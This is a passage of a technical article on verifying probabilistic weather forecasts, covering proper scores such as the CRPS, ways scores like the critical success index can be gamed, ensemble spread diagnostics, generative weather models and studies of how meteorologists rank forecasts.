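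Because the CRPS measures calibration and sharpness together, it can reveal forecasters who pass a calibration check by luck or on purpose. Gneiting and colleagues describe a head forecaster, invented by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, who assigns each forecast to one of three students at random. One student always aims too high, another aims too low, and the third overstates the uncertainty. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors offset each other, so the forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated on a standard check. The students' expected CRPS is 0.61, which is worse than the 0.56 of an ideal forecaster but better than the 0.80 of one who always issues the climate average distribution.

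### Rewarding one output at a time

Gneiting and Raftery tested several scores on 16,015 real 48-hour forecasts of sea-level air pressure, from the first half of 2000, made with a five-member ensemble at the University of Washington. The ensemble was overconfident. Its average was typically off by 3.30 millibars, but its typical spread was only 2.13, too small by a factor of about 1.55. For each forecast, they centered a bell curve on the ensemble average, set its width to the ensemble's spread times a factor r, and looked for the r that gave the best average score.

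| Score | Best factor r |
|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.62 |
| Logarithmic score | 2.41 |
| Linear score (density at the observed value) | 0.05 |
| Probability score (probability within 1 millibar of the observed value) | 0.02 |

The two proper scores rewarded forecasts with more spread. The logarithmic score rewarded the largest increase because it heavily penalised a few very overconfident forecasts. The other two scores rewarded forecasts with almost no uncertainty, although both scores sound sensible and meteorologists had used one of them, the probability score, to assess ensembles. With r at 0.02, a spread of 2.13 millibars shrinks to about 0.04 millibars.

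The probability score has the same flaw as the point for matching a storm's direction, which favoured the generator that always turned storms north. It equals the average score from drawing one value from the forecast and awarding a point if that value is within 1 millibar of the observation. Whenever a score averages the rewards of separate outputs like this, the forecast's expected score is the average of the outputs' expected rewards, weighted by the probability the forecast gives each one. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry, so no forecast can beat one that puts all its probability on the output with the highest expected reward.

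This holds for almost any reward, including ones that measure accuracy carefully. If the reward is minus the squared error of each member, the average penalty equals the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the ensemble variance. The variance only adds to the penalty, so tuning on MSE alone would lead to the same blurred map on every run. The CRPS avoids this because its second term compares members with one another, which no reward for a single output can do.

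### Small ensembles

There are two ways to calculate the CRPS from an ensemble of m members. The ordinary way treats the members as the complete forecast distribution. It averages the distance between members over all m² ordered pairs, including the m pairs that match a member with itself. Those m distances are always zero, so the average is too small, at (m − 1)/m of its value without them.

Ferro calculates the effect on incentives in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*. If the true distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an ensemble gets the best expected score when its members are drawn from a narrower curve, with a standard deviation of 0.38 for two members, 0.63 for four and 0.79 for eight. The Brier score has a similar effect. For an event with a 25% chance, two members get the best expected score if neither ever predicts it, and eight members do if each predicts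 it 21% of the time. Two members receive only half the proper credit for their distance from each other, which is the case c = ¼ in the storm example.

The fair CRPS leaves out the pairs that match a member with itself:

fair CRPS = (1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − 1/(2m(m − 1)) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs. If the members are independent draws, the expected fair CRPS is lowest when they come from the true distribution, whatever the size of the ensemble. A forecaster with one member has no such option. Ferro shows that the only fair scores for a single member are trivial ones that cannot tell a good distribution from a bad one with the same range of outcomes.

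For a yes-or-no event, an ensemble with one wrong member must get the same fair score as a perfect one. A two-member ensemble in which one member predicts rain and the other doesn't therefore gets a perfect score whether or not it rains. This is harmless when scores are averaged over many forecasts, but it makes individual scores hard to interpret. The correction that makes a score fair assumes that the members are independent. If they aren't, a different correction may be needed, and for some kinds of dependence no useful fair score exists.

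*Ensemble forecasts*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software library, recommends the ordinary score when people will make decisions directly from the ensemble members, and the fair score for judging the distribution behind them. The fair score seems better for tuning, because tuning changes the generator, which will later produce ensembles of other sizes. The choice makes little difference for large ensembles. When Ferro compared two seasonal rain forecasts, the fair scores were about 5% lower than the ordinary ones, and the ranking was the same.

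### Scoring whole maps

Most developers calculate the CRPS separately at each grid point and average the results. This tests whether the forecast gives the right range of outcomes at each place, but it doesn't measure whether the forecast captures how outcomes at different places are related.

In the storm example, an honest ensemble puts the storm in cell 4 in half of its members and in cell 7 in the other half. A second ensemble samples each cell independently, with a 50% chance of intensity 10 in each. A quarter of its members have two storms and a quarter have none, neither of which can happen. Yet each cell has the same distribution of forecast values in both ensembles, so the average CRPS is the same. If both cells drain into one river, the second ensemble wrongly gives a 25% chance of twice the possible amount of water.

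The same trick works on a full radar map. If someone shuffled the members of a perfect ensemble separately at each pixel, one map might take a pixel from the third member and its neighbour from the twentieth. The maps would turn into speckle, but every pixel's CRPS would stay exactly the same, so a good average CRPS is not evidence that the maps are realistic.

The energy score applies the pairwise form of the CRPS to whole maps:

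energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

Here X and y are lists of the values at every point, and ‖X − y‖ is the straight-line distance between them (the square root of the summed squared differences). Gneiting and Raftery show that this score is strictly proper, so in principle it detects any error in the joint distribution. In the two-cell example, the honest ensemble scores 3.54 and the one that treats the cells separately scores 4.27.

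However, the advantage shrinks on larger maps. With fifty such independent pairs of cells, the honest ensemble's energy score is only about 0.1% better. The distance adds up the differences at all cells, and with so many cells the total hardly depends on which ones vary together. A strictly proper score guarantees that an honest forecast scores best on average, but the advantage may be too small to measure or for a neural network to learn from.

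### Gaming the critical success index

The scores used to rank radar forecasts are usually simpler. One is the critical success index (CSI), which is the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. It goes back to Gilbert's reply to Finley, whose tornado forecasts scored 0.228. The CSI ignores correct forecasts of no event, so a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero, but one who predicts tornadoes too often can game the score.

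Suppose each of 100 grid cells has a 30% chance of rain, and a calibrated generator draws one map. The map will show rain in about 30 cells, and rain will fall in about 30, but often not the same ones. The expected counts are 9 hits, 21 misses and 21 false alarms, which give a CSI of 9/51, or about 0.18. A map that shows rain everywhere has 30 hits, no misses and 70 false alarms, for a CSI of 0.30. Its frequency bias is 3.3, because it predicts rain in 100 cells and only about 30 will have it.

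There is a simple rule for when an extra forecast of rain pays. Let O be the number of cells where it rains, H the hits and A the false alarms, so that CSI = H/(O + A). Changing one cell from dry to rain, where the chance of rain is p, adds p to the expected hits and 1 − p to the expected false alarms. The index rises if

(H + p) / (O + A + 1 − p) > H / (O + A),

which simplifies to p/(1 − p) > CSI, or

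p > CSI / (1 + CSI).

(This treats the ratio of expected counts as the expected score, which is accurate when there are many cells.) At a CSI of 0.30, forecasting rain wherever the chance is above 23% maximizes the expected score. The threshold can never exceed 50%, and it falls as the weather gets harder to predict, so the incentive to exaggerate is strongest where forecasters know least. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, found the same rule for the F1 score, a common machine learning measure that ranks forecasts in the same order as the CSI. They also note that a classifier with no information scores best by predicting yes for every case.

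The false alarm ratio (FAR), the share of rain forecasts that turn out wrong, instead rewards forecasting rain in fewer cells. Adding a cell lowers the expected FAR only if rain is more likely there than it is on average in the cells already forecast wet. A forecaster therefore gets the lowest expected FAR by forecasting rain only in the cell where it is most likely.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 cells have a 60% chance of rain, 30 have a 30% chance and 50 have a 5% chance. The last column shows the equitable threat score (ETS), Gilbert's other proposal, which subtracts the hits expected by chance from both the numerator and the denominator of the CSI.

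| Map | Rain cells forecast | CSI | FAR | Frequency bias | ETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One honest draw | 23.5 on average | 0.27 | 57% | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Rain where the chance is 60% | 20 | 0.38 | 40% | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Rain where the chance is 30% or more | 50 | 0.40 | 58% | 2.1 | 0.23 |
| Rain everywhere | 100 | 0.24 | 77% | 4.3 | 0 |

The map with rain in 50 cells gets the best CSI, even though 30 of those cells each have a less than even chance of rain. The map with rain in 20 cells gets the best FAR and ETS. The honest draw is the only map with the right amount of rain, but it isn't best on any of the three scores.

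Xu and colleagues rank frames by both the CSI and the FAR when they tune SynCast. Using both can balance the CSI's reward for forecasting too much rain against the FAR's reward for forecasting too little, provided some cells are much likelier to have rain than others. When all cells have the same 30% chance, the FAR is 70% for any map with rain in it, so only the CSI distinguishes between the maps, and rain everywhere still scores best. A penalty on frequency bias would rule out that map. But each of these scores is computed from one yes-or-no map at a time, so although a well-chosen combination may give the right total amount of rain, it doesn't reward showing different outcomes in different members.

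### Judging only the disasters

A proper score can also stop rewarding honest forecasts if people apply it only to selected cases. After a flood or a financial crash, people ask who predicted it and rarely check for false alarms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this rewards anyone who always predicts disaster. One of its examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

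Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A third of the variance was predictable. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and stated the remaining uncertainty correctly. The unconditional forecaster always forecast the full bell curve. The extremist knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives each forecaster's average CRPS, where lower is better.

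| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but scores best on the highest outcomes. An extreme outcome usually results partly from something forecasters could have known and partly from bad luck. When the outcome was 2, the perfect forecast was centred on 0.67 on average, because nobody could have foreseen the rest. The extremist's was centred on 3.17, which was slightly closer. The extremist loses this advantage when outcomes are predictable enough for the perfect forecaster to foresee the extremes.

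Selecting or reweighting outcomes can make a proper score reward a distorted forecast. If outcome y counts with weight w(y), the forecast with the best expected score is proportional to w(y)g(y), where g(y) is the true density. Suppose the chance of a severe storm is 10%. If only the storms count, the best forecast is 100%. If storms count five times as much as other outcomes, the best forecast is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%.

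This is a practical danger for tuning because severe storms are rare, and developers may want to show them to the model more often. If they choose training cases because a storm followed, the model will learn to predict storms too often, even with a proper score. They can safely choose cases by what was known beforehand, such as a radar pattern that often precedes storms, because those cases include the times when no storm came. Lerch and colleagues likewise found that evaluators can safely sort cases by the forecast but not by the outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that checks its sales forecasts only after running out of strawberries. The shop will conclude that the forecasts were too low, even if they were calibrated.

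People who care mainly about extremes can use the threshold-weighted CRPS. It keeps every case but gives more weight to high thresholds:

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

When the score puts weight only on values above 1.64, which 5% of outcomes exceeded, it evaluates the forecast probabilities of extreme values on every occasion, whether or not an extreme occurs. It therefore penalizes false alarms as much as it should. The perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

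The first two scores are so close because most of the cases provide little information about extremes. The weighting also doesn't necessarily make it easier to find the better forecast. In simulations where one of two competing forecasts was the true distribution, Lerch and colleagues identified it more often with the ordinary logarithmic score than with weighted scores whose weights covered only the far tail.

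## How can one tell whether an ensemble's spread is right?

A proper score such as the CRPS gets worse when an ensemble is too narrow, too wide or centred in the wrong place, so forecasters can't tell from a poor score which fault to fix. To check the spread itself, they compare how much the members differ from one another with how much the members differ from the weather that followed. If the members are a fair sample of the possible outcomes, the real outcome should look like one more member.

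### Why spread should match error

Let x₁ to x_M be the members' forecasts of one quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, let x̄ be their average and let y be the observed value. Each member's error is the sum of its distance from the average and the average's own error:

xᵢ − y = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − y).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

average of (xᵢ − y)² = (x̄ − y)² + average of (xᵢ − x̄)².

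The cross term vanishes because the members' differences from their own average add up to zero, so the average squared error of single members equals the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the ensemble variance. This is true of any set of numbers, including a bad ensemble.

Now suppose that the members and the truth are exchangeable, which means that swapping the truth with any member would not change the statistics. A member then differs from the truth by as much, on average, as it differs from another member. Let D be the expected squared difference between any two of them. The left side of the identity has the expected value D. The usual estimate of the variance, s², divides the sum of the squared distances from the mean by M − 1, and its expected value is D/2. The last term divides the same sum by M, so its expected value is (M − 1)/M × D/2. Subtracting it from D leaves

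expected (x̄ − y)² = (M + 1)/M × D/2 = (M + 1)/M × expected s².

Taking square roots shows that the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the ensemble mean should equal the spread times √((M + 1)/M). The factor is 1.22 for two members, 1.06 for eight and 1.01 for fifty. It exceeds 1 because the average of a few members differs slightly from the true centre of the distribution. Forecasters usually report the ratio of spread to error, with this correction, so that a calibrated ensemble scores 1 and one that is too narrow scores less.

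Fortin and colleagues proved in 2014 that the formula needs only exchangeability. They also corrected the common mistake of averaging the spreads themselves over many days. The correct method is to average the variances and then take the square root. If a large calibrated ensemble has a spread of 1 °C on half the days and 3 °C on the other half, its mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and its RMSE is 2.24 °C. Averaging the two spreads gives only 2 °C, which makes the ensemble seem about 11% too narrow.

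Model bias and observation errors can also make the spread look too small, because they increase the measured error without increasing the spread. A model that is always a degree too warm, for example, has a larger error whatever its spread. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, describe the usual corrections, which subtract the squared average bias and the variance of the observation errors from the mean squared error.

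### How members can improve without better forecasts

The identity also shows how an ensemble's members can become more accurate without new information about the weather. Suppose a large calibrated ensemble has a spread of 2 °C and normally distributed errors, and someone moves every member halfway towards the ensemble mean.

| Spread (°C) | RMSE of ensemble mean | RMSE of single members | Outcomes inside the ensemble's 90% range | CRPS |
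|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 90% | 1.13 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 59% | 1.22 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% | 1.60 |

Halving the spread makes single members 21% more accurate, but it doesn't improve the ensemble mean and makes the stated uncertainty much worse. If a model's individual forecasts improve after tuning, developers therefore need to check whether the ensemble mean became more accurate, the spread narrowed, or both. A narrower spread is an improvement only if the ensemble was too wide before.

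Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, saw the reverse when they turned four deterministic weather models into ensembles by adding random noise to the networks' weights. Single members were consistently less accurate than the original model, but the average of the members was more accurate at all but the shortest lead times.

### Reliability diagrams and rank histograms

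A reliability diagram tests the probabilities directly. Forecasters group the occasions on which the ensemble gave an event the same probability, and plot how often the event happened against that probability. The points lie on the diagonal if the ensemble is calibrated. An overconfident ensemble produces a flatter line, because events given a low probability happen more often than forecast and events given a high probability happen less often.

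The overconfident forecaster in the previous section, who said 10% and 90%, has two points on such a line. Both lie exactly halfway between the diagonal and the overall frequency of rain, where forecasts have zero skill by the Brier score.

A rank histogram tests the whole range of values without requiring forecasters to choose an event. For each forecast, they sort the members from lowest to highest and record where the observation falls. Nine members leave ten slots, including one below the lowest member and one above the highest. If the observation is exchangeable with the members, it is equally likely to fall in any slot, so the histogram is flat, with 10% of cases in each slot.

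A U-shaped histogram means that the observation falls in the outer slots too often, usually because the ensemble is too narrow. With nine members, the observation falls outside the range of a calibrated ensemble in 20% of cases. If the members vary only half as much as the truth around the same centre, the share rises to about 48%. A dome-shaped histogram usually means that the ensemble is too wide, and a sloping one usually means that it is biased.

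### Errors that cancel

Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns that an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram. In his example of a head forecaster with three students, too many observations fall in the outer slots for two of the students and too many fall in the middle for the third, so the errors cancel out in the combined histogram. A U-shaped histogram can also mislead, because an ensemble with the right spread will produce one if it is too warm on half the days and too cold on the rest.

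Dirkson and Buehner show that an ensemble with a single, consistent fault can pass both tests. They simulated 100,000 forecasts, each with 50 members, and made the forecasts vary twice as much from case to case as the truth did. The spread matched the error and the rank histogram was flat. But the parameters they chose imply that when the ensemble averaged 2 units above normal, the truth averaged only about 1.1 above normal. The members differed enough from one another to cover the error this exaggeration caused. The reliability diagram revealed the fault by showing that the ensemble gave extreme values much too high a probability.

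They found a similar pattern in one summer of five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's operational 20-member ensemble. Over part of the southeastern United States, the forecasts varied too much from day to day. After bias correction, the spread matched the error and the rank histogram was roughly flat, but the ensemble still predicted unusually high temperatures too often.

A low ratio of spread to error does not always mean that the ensemble should be wider, either. In another simulation, the members again varied twice as much as the truth, but the spread was 0.63 and the error 1.0. Halving every member's departure from normal corrects the fault completely, reducing both the spread and the error to 0.32. Dirkson and Buehner also tried adding random noise to the members until the spread matched the error, which made the histogram flat but the excess variability worse. They recommend checking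 separately whether the forecasts have the right average, whether they vary as much as the truth, and whether members correlate with one another as strongly as they do with the truth.

### Is the spread larger when the error is larger?

An ensemble can score well on all these tests on average and still contain no information about the particular day. The archive images issued every evening have the right spread on average, but that spread is the same before a calm night as before a stormy one. A user deciding whether to trust today's forecast wants to know whether it is less certain than usual.

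The correlation between spread and error over many days is hard to interpret, because even a perfect ensemble need not have a high one (Whitaker and Loughe, 1998, *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*). Each day's error is a single random draw, so it can be tiny even on a very uncertain day. If the spread is 1 °C on half the days and 3 °C on the others, and the errors follow bell curves of exactly those widths, the correlation between the spread and the size of the error is 0.51. With spreads of 1.8 and 2.2 °C, split the same way, it is only 0.13. The correlation therefore depends on how much predictability varies as well as on how good the ensemble is.

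A better test groups the days by spread and compares the spread with the RMSE in each group. But small ensembles fail this test even when calibrated, because some days land in the high-spread group only by chance, which makes the RMSE in that group smaller than the spread. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, simulated 200,000 perfectly calibrated forecasts and found that the line relating squared error to variance was too flat with 11 members and close to the diagonal with 250.

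Reliability diagrams have the same problem. Spaeth and Roberts show that the expected slope for a calibrated ensemble is

1 − (variance due to sampling) / (total variance of the stated probabilities).

Suppose the true chance of rain is 20% on half the days and 40% on the others. The true probabilities have a variance of 0.01, and estimating them from M ensemble members adds a sampling variance of 0.2/M. The expected slope is then 0.33 with ten members and 0.71 with fifty, although both ensembles are drawn from the correct distribution. Comparing a small ensemble with the diagonal would therefore make it look badly overconfident. Spaeth and Roberts instead use the ensemble data to estimate the expected slope, without using observations.

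An ensemble can also rank days correctly by uncertainty while getting the size of that uncertainty wrong. In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), an ensemble of river-flow predictions had more spread where errors were larger, but the spread was too small by a factor of 2.1 at the lowest predicted flows and 4.3 at the highest. Multiplying every spread by one number would therefore leave the ensemble overconfident about floods. The spread was too small partly because disagreement between members can't reveal errors they all share, such as those in the weather data that drive the river model. *SimCast-S2S* (2026) reports a similar result for rain forecasts several weeks ahead. Both its diffusion model and ECMWF's ensemble had too little spread overall, but their spread and error were highly correlated.

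Correcting the average can remove useful information. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) found that statistical corrections to temperature and river forecasts could make spread match error as well as in a perfect ensemble, but might lose the information in the spread's variation.

### Spread in generative weather models

GenCast, a global diffusion model from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example of a well-calibrated generative weather model. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) tested its 50-member ensembles on weather from 2019. The ratio of spread to error was typically just below 1 and the rank histograms were mostly flat, much like those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The individual maps also had nearly the same power spectrum as real weather, so a model can be both realistic and well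 calibrated, at least before preference tuning.

Price and colleagues also trained a deterministic model with the same architecture and made an ensemble by adding noise to its starting conditions. That ensemble was consistently overconfident, with U-shaped histograms, and its maps were blurred. The good spread therefore seems to come from learning to sample different outcomes rather than from the architecture.

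Price and colleagues compared the forecasts with a single best estimate of the weather, as is standard. An earlier version of their paper, *GenCast* (2023), explains that this favours ensembles that are too narrow at short lead times, because it treats the uncertain starting state as known. Good calibration over 15 days doesn't guarantee good calibration over a season. In *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, the reliability diagrams for temperature lay close to the line of no skill.

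Ensembles from other global models are usually somewhat too narrow. Adamov and colleagues compared several on 112 starting times in 2023 and 2024, using ten members and averaging over seven weather variables. The table includes AIFS-ENS, which is ECMWF's generative model, and an ensemble made by adding noise to the weights of AIFS, the deterministic counterpart of AIFS-ENS. CRPS skill is measured against climatology, and higher is better.

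| Ensemble | CRPS skill, day 5 | Spread/error, day 5 | Spread/error, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-ENS | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AIFS with noisy weights | 0.54 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| ECMWF physics-based ensemble | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

AIFS with noisy weights has the best ratio on day 5, but AIFS-ENS makes better forecasts. The ratios in the table also describe single grid points. When Adamov and colleagues averaged each map over the whole area, the noisy ensemble's ratio on day 10 was 2.5, which means its spread was far too wide. Each member keeps the same altered weights throughout the forecast, and these push its whole map in one direction, so errors that look reasonable at each point do not cancel in the average. Checks of a tuned model should therefore measure the spread of regional totals as well as that of single pixels.

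The results also depend on lead time and variable. In *FourCastNet 3* (2025), rank histograms showed too much spread at six hours and too little from 24 hours, then gradually flattened. In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026), AIFS-ENS began with too much spread in wind speed about 5 km up, but after about day 10 its ratio was the closest to 1 of three ensembles.

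Narrow ensembles are a bigger problem in rain and storm forecasting. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) tested a generative radar model with 16 members on American storms. The spread grew with lead time, as it should, but the ratio of spread to error stayed at about 0.43, compared with 0.97 for a calibrated ensemble of that size. *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) also found too little spread in five-member ensembles from StormCast, a diffusion model of storms. Neither result involves preference tuning, so a radar model's ensembles may already be much too narrow when tuning starts.

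A model that estimates current rain from satellite images produces more realistic maps than PDIR-Now, an operational satellite product, but its maps vary too little in where the rain falls. Janner, Polz and colleagues describe the model in *A rainfall estimation ensemble method using a cGAN*, a preprint from August 2026. They trained it on German radar data with a penalty that combined the squared error with a realism score from a second network. Over six months of 2019, its maps had a more realistic power spectrum and more realistic heavy rain than PDIR-Now's, and its critical success index for hourly rain was 0.38, against 0.21 for PDIR-Now.

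Janner and colleagues made a 200-member ensemble by running the generator repeatedly with different parts of the network switched off at random. The amount of rain varied enough to include the radar value in many cases, but the location varied too little. In an August scene with scattered storms, the members shown had similar storms in nearly the same positions. In a May scene with more widespread rain, the locations varied more, but all three members shown had rain in a western area where the radar showed none.

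Janner and colleagues suggest two causes of the overconfidence: the training penalty judges one map at a time, so it does not reward the generator for exploring different locations, and the satellite image largely determines where the generator puts the rain. As evidence for the second, they point out that the ensemble members agreed more in August, when the storms had a clear satellite signature, than in May. But a calibrated ensemble should also be narrower when the satellite image is more informative, so this difference does not show that the image causes the overconfidence. They also did not compare ensembles trained with and without the second network, so it is unclear whether training for realism reduced the spread.

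They judged the spread of rain locations from selected scenes, without a spread-to-error ratio or a rank histogram. If the ensemble members and the radar map are exchangeable, two members should resemble each other as much, on average, as a member resembles the radar map. Comparing the fractions skill score for pairs of members with the score for members against radar would measure how much too similar the members' rain locations are, and at what scale.

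## What do people reward when they judge forecasts by eye?

The tests in the previous section need many ensembles and many outcomes. Someone who ranks forecasts for preference tuning usually sees only a few maps of one case. Whether they also see the outcome largely determines what their ranking measures.

### Consistency, quality and value

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three things people mean when they call a forecast good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and the weather that follows. Value is the benefit people get from using forecasts to make decisions.

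A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain but says 60% to be on the safe side is inconsistent, whether or not it rains. Proper scores discourage this. A forecaster who issues a single map as if it were certain is also inconsistent, unless they have no doubts. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy, who called ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency", which usually does the most damage to a forecast's quality and value.

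Murphy also warned that a forecast that scores better on one measure of quality is not necessarily more valuable. For example, the averaged map with two weak storms has the lowest squared error but gives a flood-prone town no warning.

People who rank forecasts after seeing the outcome are judging quality, probably mixed with their own ideas about value. Those who rank them beforehand can only compare each forecast with what they expect to happen, so their ranking can be no better informed than their own forecast would be. This resembles judging consistency, but it compares the forecast with the judge's beliefs instead of the forecaster's.

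### Finer grids and better-looking storms

Long before generative models, when faster computers allowed finer grids, meteorologists found that forecasts could look more realistic without scoring much better. *Does Increasing Horizontal Resolution Produce Better Forecasts?* (Mass, Ovens and colleagues, 2001) reviewed earlier studies that judged forecasts by eye, which suggested that grid spacings of 10 km or less generally produce more realistic structures, especially in weather shaped by mountains or the daily cycle of heating. The few long-term studies that used numerical scores found diminishing returns below about 10 km.

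Mass and colleagues then scored two years of the University of Washington's daily forecasts against weather stations in western Washington State. The forecasts used grid spacings of 36, 12 and 4 km.

| Variable | From 36 to 12 km | From 12 to 4 km |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Better | Generally worse, but better for heavy rain on windward slopes |
| Temperature and wind | Much better | Slightly better |
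| Sea-level pressure | Little change | Little change |

The double penalty may explain part of the disappointing result at 4 km. But the 4 km grid also produced too much rain over windward slopes and crests, an error in amount. Mass and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only periods when the model had predicted the large-scale weather well. Skill rose by nearly the same amount at all three grid spacings. If misplaced weather systems had been hiding the benefit of the 4 km grid, this selection should have helped that grid most.

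Roberts and Lean also began by cautioning that more realistic rain forecasts are not necessarily more accurate. Their 1 km forecasts were the most skilful only at scales well above the grid spacing, so the maps showed finer detail than people could rely on.

### Forecasters who preferred the lower-scoring model

Kain, Baldwin and colleagues (2003), in *Subjective Verification of Numerical Models as a Component of a Broader Interaction*, tested forecasters' preferences more directly. In a seven-week experiment in Norman, Oklahoma, in spring 2001, teams of severe-storm forecasters and modelling experts used two versions of the same American weather model. Eta was the operational version. EtaKF had the same grid spacing but smoothed its fields much less and calculated thunderstorms differently, so its rain had more small, intense features.

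Forecasters liked EtaKF partly because its rain often looked more like a radar image. They also liked that it seemed to predict more accurately when storms would begin in some severe weather, and that its method of calculating storms was closer to how they think about them.

Each day, a team rated its confidence in each model's forecast from 0 to 10. The next morning, the same team compared the forecasts with radar and hourly weather reports and rated them again, from 0 if the model had missed every significant feature to 10 if it had captured them all. The table gives the average ratings for the rain forecasts.

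| Forecasts compared | Model | Confidence beforehand | Rating the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 started at midnight UTC | Eta | 4.73 | 5.03 |
| | EtaKF | 6.17 | 5.57 |
| 34 started at noon UTC | Eta | 4.76 | 4.91 |
| | EtaKF | 6.38 | 6.35 |

The teams preferred EtaKF both before and after the event, although the next-day difference for the midnight forecasts could easily be chance. But the equitable threat score (ETS), which the US weather service relied on heavily, was somewhat higher for Eta, especially for predicting whether it would rain at all. EtaKF also predicted rain more often, which tends to inflate the ETS, so its real disadvantage on that score may have been larger.

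The forecasters weren't necessarily wrong, because they were mainly interested in when and where new storms would form, and the ETS gives no credit for a storm that forms at the right time in a neighbouring grid cell. But the same people gave both ratings, and Kain and colleagues acknowledge that participants already favoured particular models, so a team that trusted EtaKF one day may have rated it generously the next.

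For individual forecasts, the ratings given before and after the event were almost unrelated. On 1 May 2001, a team expected a cold front to cross the northern plains. EtaKF predicted early storms along the southern part of the front, but Eta did not. The team gave Eta's two runs confidence ratings of 8 and 7, and gave both EtaKF runs a 6. Storms then formed near Sioux City, Iowa, within the forecast period, and the next day EtaKF's runs received ratings of 7 and 9, while Eta's received 5 and 3. Over the whole experiment, the teams showed little or no ability to tell in advance how good a particular forecast would be or which model would do better on a given day.

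Kain and colleagues had told the teams to concentrate on areas where the models disagreed, so these cases were unusually hard. But preference tuning also relies on cases where outputs differ, since people cannot usefully rank identical maps. Raters have to judge which of several forecasts for the same case is best, and these experts could hardly tell before the event.

### The DGMR study

Ravuri and colleagues ran the best-known expert study of a generative forecast model, with 56 Met Office meteorologists. They compared their model, DGMR, with two others. One, PySTEPS, is a standard system that moves the current rain along its estimated path and adds random variations. The other, a neural network with a design called axial attention, predicts probabilities for each grid cell separately. The experts saw its most probable value in each cell.

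Each meteorologist ranked forecasts for a different set of 20 events from 2019, ten with medium rain (above 5 mm an hour) and ten with heavy rain (above 10 mm an hour). The chief meteorologist, who was independent of the research team, chose 141 days with suitable weather, and a program then picked the rainiest areas, each 256 km across. For every event, the form showed the radar map at the start, the observed rain 30, 60 and 90 minutes later, and one forecast from each system for the same times. Ravuri and colleagues hid the systems' names, shuffled the order of the forecasts, and asked the meteorologists to base their preferences on their opinion of "accuracy and value", which in Murphy's terms combines quality and value.

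DGMR came first in 89% of the medium-rain cases and 90% of the heavy-rain cases. The chief meteorologist also chose three difficult events for all 56 meteorologists to judge. DGMR was the first choice of 93% of them for showers over eastern Scotland and of 73% for each of the other two events.

The numerical scores were much less one-sided:

| Measure | DGMR | PySTEPS | Axial attention |
|---|---|---|---|
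| CRPS in single 1 km cells | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| CRPS over larger areas | Good, and better than PySTEPS for the heaviest rain in an area | Good | Clearly worse from 4 km upwards |
| Critical success index | Better than PySTEPS | Worst | Better than PySTEPS |
| Fine detail (power spectrum) | Close to real rain | Close to real rain | Blurred, with an effective resolution of 16 km after 90 minutes |

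PySTEPS produced realistic detail but placed rain less accurately than the axial attention network, which blurred it. Of the three, only DGMR did well on both accuracy and realism, so it would probably have won whether the experts cared about one or some mixture of the two. The size of its lead therefore doesn't show how much the experts valued either quality.

Ravuri and colleagues interviewed ten of the meteorologists and concluded that visual realism had not swayed them. The meteorologists said they weighed location, extent, motion and intensity against one another. They criticised PySTEPS for "positional errors" and for rain that was too intense, which are complaints about accuracy. But they also called the axial attention maps "too bland", "blocky" and "unrealistic", although they thought the extent of the rain was good, so appearance seems to have had some influence. People's explanations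 of their own choices are also weak evidence about what influenced them.

The ranking contains almost no information about calibration. Each expert saw only one DGMR forecast per event, so they could not see how much DGMR's forecasts for that event varied. Some described DGMR as "representing the risk best", but a single map doesn't give a probability of rain. The experts also judged DGMR without the adjustment that Ravuri and colleagues used to increase its spread and improve its calibration. They might have ranked the adjusted version differently, but only because of how the rain looked or where it fell in one map.

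Ravuri and colleagues separately tested how useful the ensembles were. Using a simple model of decisions and three rainfall totals, they calculated how much a user would gain by acting on probabilities from 20 ensemble members, and DGMR gave the highest value. That calculation is better evidence about the probabilities than the ranking is.

### Ranking forecasts without the outcome

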